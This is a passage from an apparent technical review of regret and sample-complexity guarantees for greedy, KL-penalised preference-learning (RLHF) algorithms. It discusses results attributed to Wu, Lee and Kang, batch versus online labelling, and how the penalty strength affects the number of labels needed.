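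They describe each response by a list of known features, φ, and assume that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of φ_Aᵀ Θ φ_B. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping A and B reverses the sign of this product. The model allows preferences to form a cycle. Suppose the features of three letters, A, B and C, are arrows of length 1 in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart in counterclockwise order. If Θ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 70 per cent of the time.

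As Wu and colleagues do for general preferences, Lee and colleagues measure regret against the equilibrium of the game with penalties. With d features, the regret of their greedy algorithm grows as the smaller of

d⁴ (log T)² / (βC) and d² √(T/C) log T.

Neither expression is exponential in 1/β, but the algorithm needs an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction of the features. C measures how well that policy covers the direction it covers least, and is at most 1/d. One response in every comparison comes from the exploration policy, so the greedy policy, which supplies the other, doesn't have to explore.

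Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could get such coverage by sampling from several language models or at different levels of randomness. The bound is still loose. It exceeds the largest possible loss for at least the first 20 million rounds when there are ten features, β is 0.02, C is the best possible and all omitted constants are set to 1.

### Judging only the top response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that greedy learning can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. This is a stronger guarantee than logarithmic regret, but it applies to a different kind of loss. Kang's "temperature-zero regret" compares the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest with that of the best response. It excludes the responses that the model writes to collect feedback.

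The result requires that the candidate rewards include the true one and form a compact set, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the rest. The best response must also score higher than the second-best by at least some fixed margin, under every candidate reward and for essentially every prompt.

Because of the margin, mistakes quickly become rare as answers accumulate. If the best response is worth 1 more than its only rival and the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.5, the estimate ranks the wrong response first about 2.3 per cent of the time. Four times as many answers halve the standard error and reduce this chance to about 0.003 per cent. The KL-penalised loss falls only to about a quarter of its earlier value, because the policy's probabilities still have to converge. When the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially, the total expected loss from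 mistakes stays finite, even over infinitely many rounds.

A margin is implausible for text, because changing one word of the best response can produce another that is almost exactly as good. Kang defends the assumption by noting that people can't reliably distinguish very small differences, and treats it as a condition on the candidate responses that the reference model supports. Even then, a developer could rank only a sample of the responses a language model might write, and that sample might not contain the best one.

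Kang tested the idea on a simulated problem with six responses. The total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, even though the policy kept choosing responses at random. But Kang searched for a problem with a large margin, rejecting 46 randomly generated problems before finding one. The test also didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the candidate rewards included one that ranks all six responses equally.

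### Every round or one batch?

The online versions of all these greedy algorithms require a new label in every round. Dropping optimism reduces computation but not the time spent waiting for labels, so it doesn't explain why developers can collect labels in a few large batches.

Coverage is a better explanation. Wu and colleagues have a second theorem in which the program fits a reward to a fixed set of comparisons and never asks for more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy is within ε of π* with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

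6 e^(1 + 2/β) C₀ log(N/δ) / (βε).

N is the number of candidate rewards, and C₀ measures how well the comparisons cover the reference model's responses. C₀ is about 1 if people compare pairs of responses from the reference model.

The KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary in this program. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no candidate policy can produce a response more than e^(1/β) times as often as the reference model does, so data that cover the reference model also cover every candidate to some degree. InstructGPT's training roughly fits this description, since most of the responses people ranked came from supervised models, and a supervised model was also the reference.

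Lee and colleagues also analyse a method called explore-then-commit. For the first T₀ rounds, both responses come from the exploration policy, and people compare them. The program then fits the preferences once, calculates the equilibrium and uses that policy for the remaining rounds without asking again. As in REGIME, all the answers could arrive in one batch. The number of labels grows as

√(rT/β) / C²,

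where r measures the complexity of Θ. With ten features, r = 1, β = 1, the best possible C and all other factors set to 1, this is 100,000 labels for a million rounds, or a million labels for 100 million rounds. The regret grows at the same rate, √T, so in the long run this method loses more than greedy sampling with a label in every round.

### The strength of the penalty

The guarantees for a single batch and for greedy sampling are strongest when the penalty is strong, but π* then stays close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a question once in a million attempts. The right answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The table shows how often π* gives the right answer, and the number of labels in Wu and colleagues' batch formula with 1,000 candidate rewards, a C₀ of 1, an ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence:

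| β | How often π* is right | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times in a million | about 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 per cent | about 8 trillion |
| 0.02 | almost always | about 2 × 10⁴⁸ |

With β = 1, an algorithm could have zero regret and still be wrong almost every time, because regret compares it with a policy that is also wrong almost every time. Even in the earlier example, where the reference model writes the good response half the time, replacing it with π* raises the objective by only 0.12, so reaching an ε of 0.1 requires little improvement over the reference model.

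InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, for which the formula gives an impractically large number of labels. If rewards range over more than 1, the exponential factor is larger still, because the formula for π* depends on the range divided by β. These are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues write that they don't know whether the exponential factor is necessary. Kang's limit has a similar factor, which for comparisons of two responses grows at least as fast as e^(8B/β), where B is the largest size of a reward after subtracting the reference model's average. With B = 1, e^(8B/β) is about 3,000 for a β of 1 and about 10¹⁷⁴ for a β of 0.02.

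A weak penalty also undermines the argument that algorithms can collect the data they need without deliberate exploration. If the reference model writes two responses equally often but the fitted reward ranks them in the wrong order, a β of 0.02 would make the current policy write the better one about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Wu and colleagues' algorithm would still collect it often, because one response in each pair comes from the reference model. But if the reference model wrote the better response only once in a million attempts, people would have to compare about a million pairs before they could expect to see it.

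The proofs also assume that the program can calculate π* exactly. This requires Z, a sum over every possible response, which no computer can work out for a language model. Developers instead approximate π* with PPO or a similar method. If training narrows the policy to a few responses, it may lack the variety of π*.
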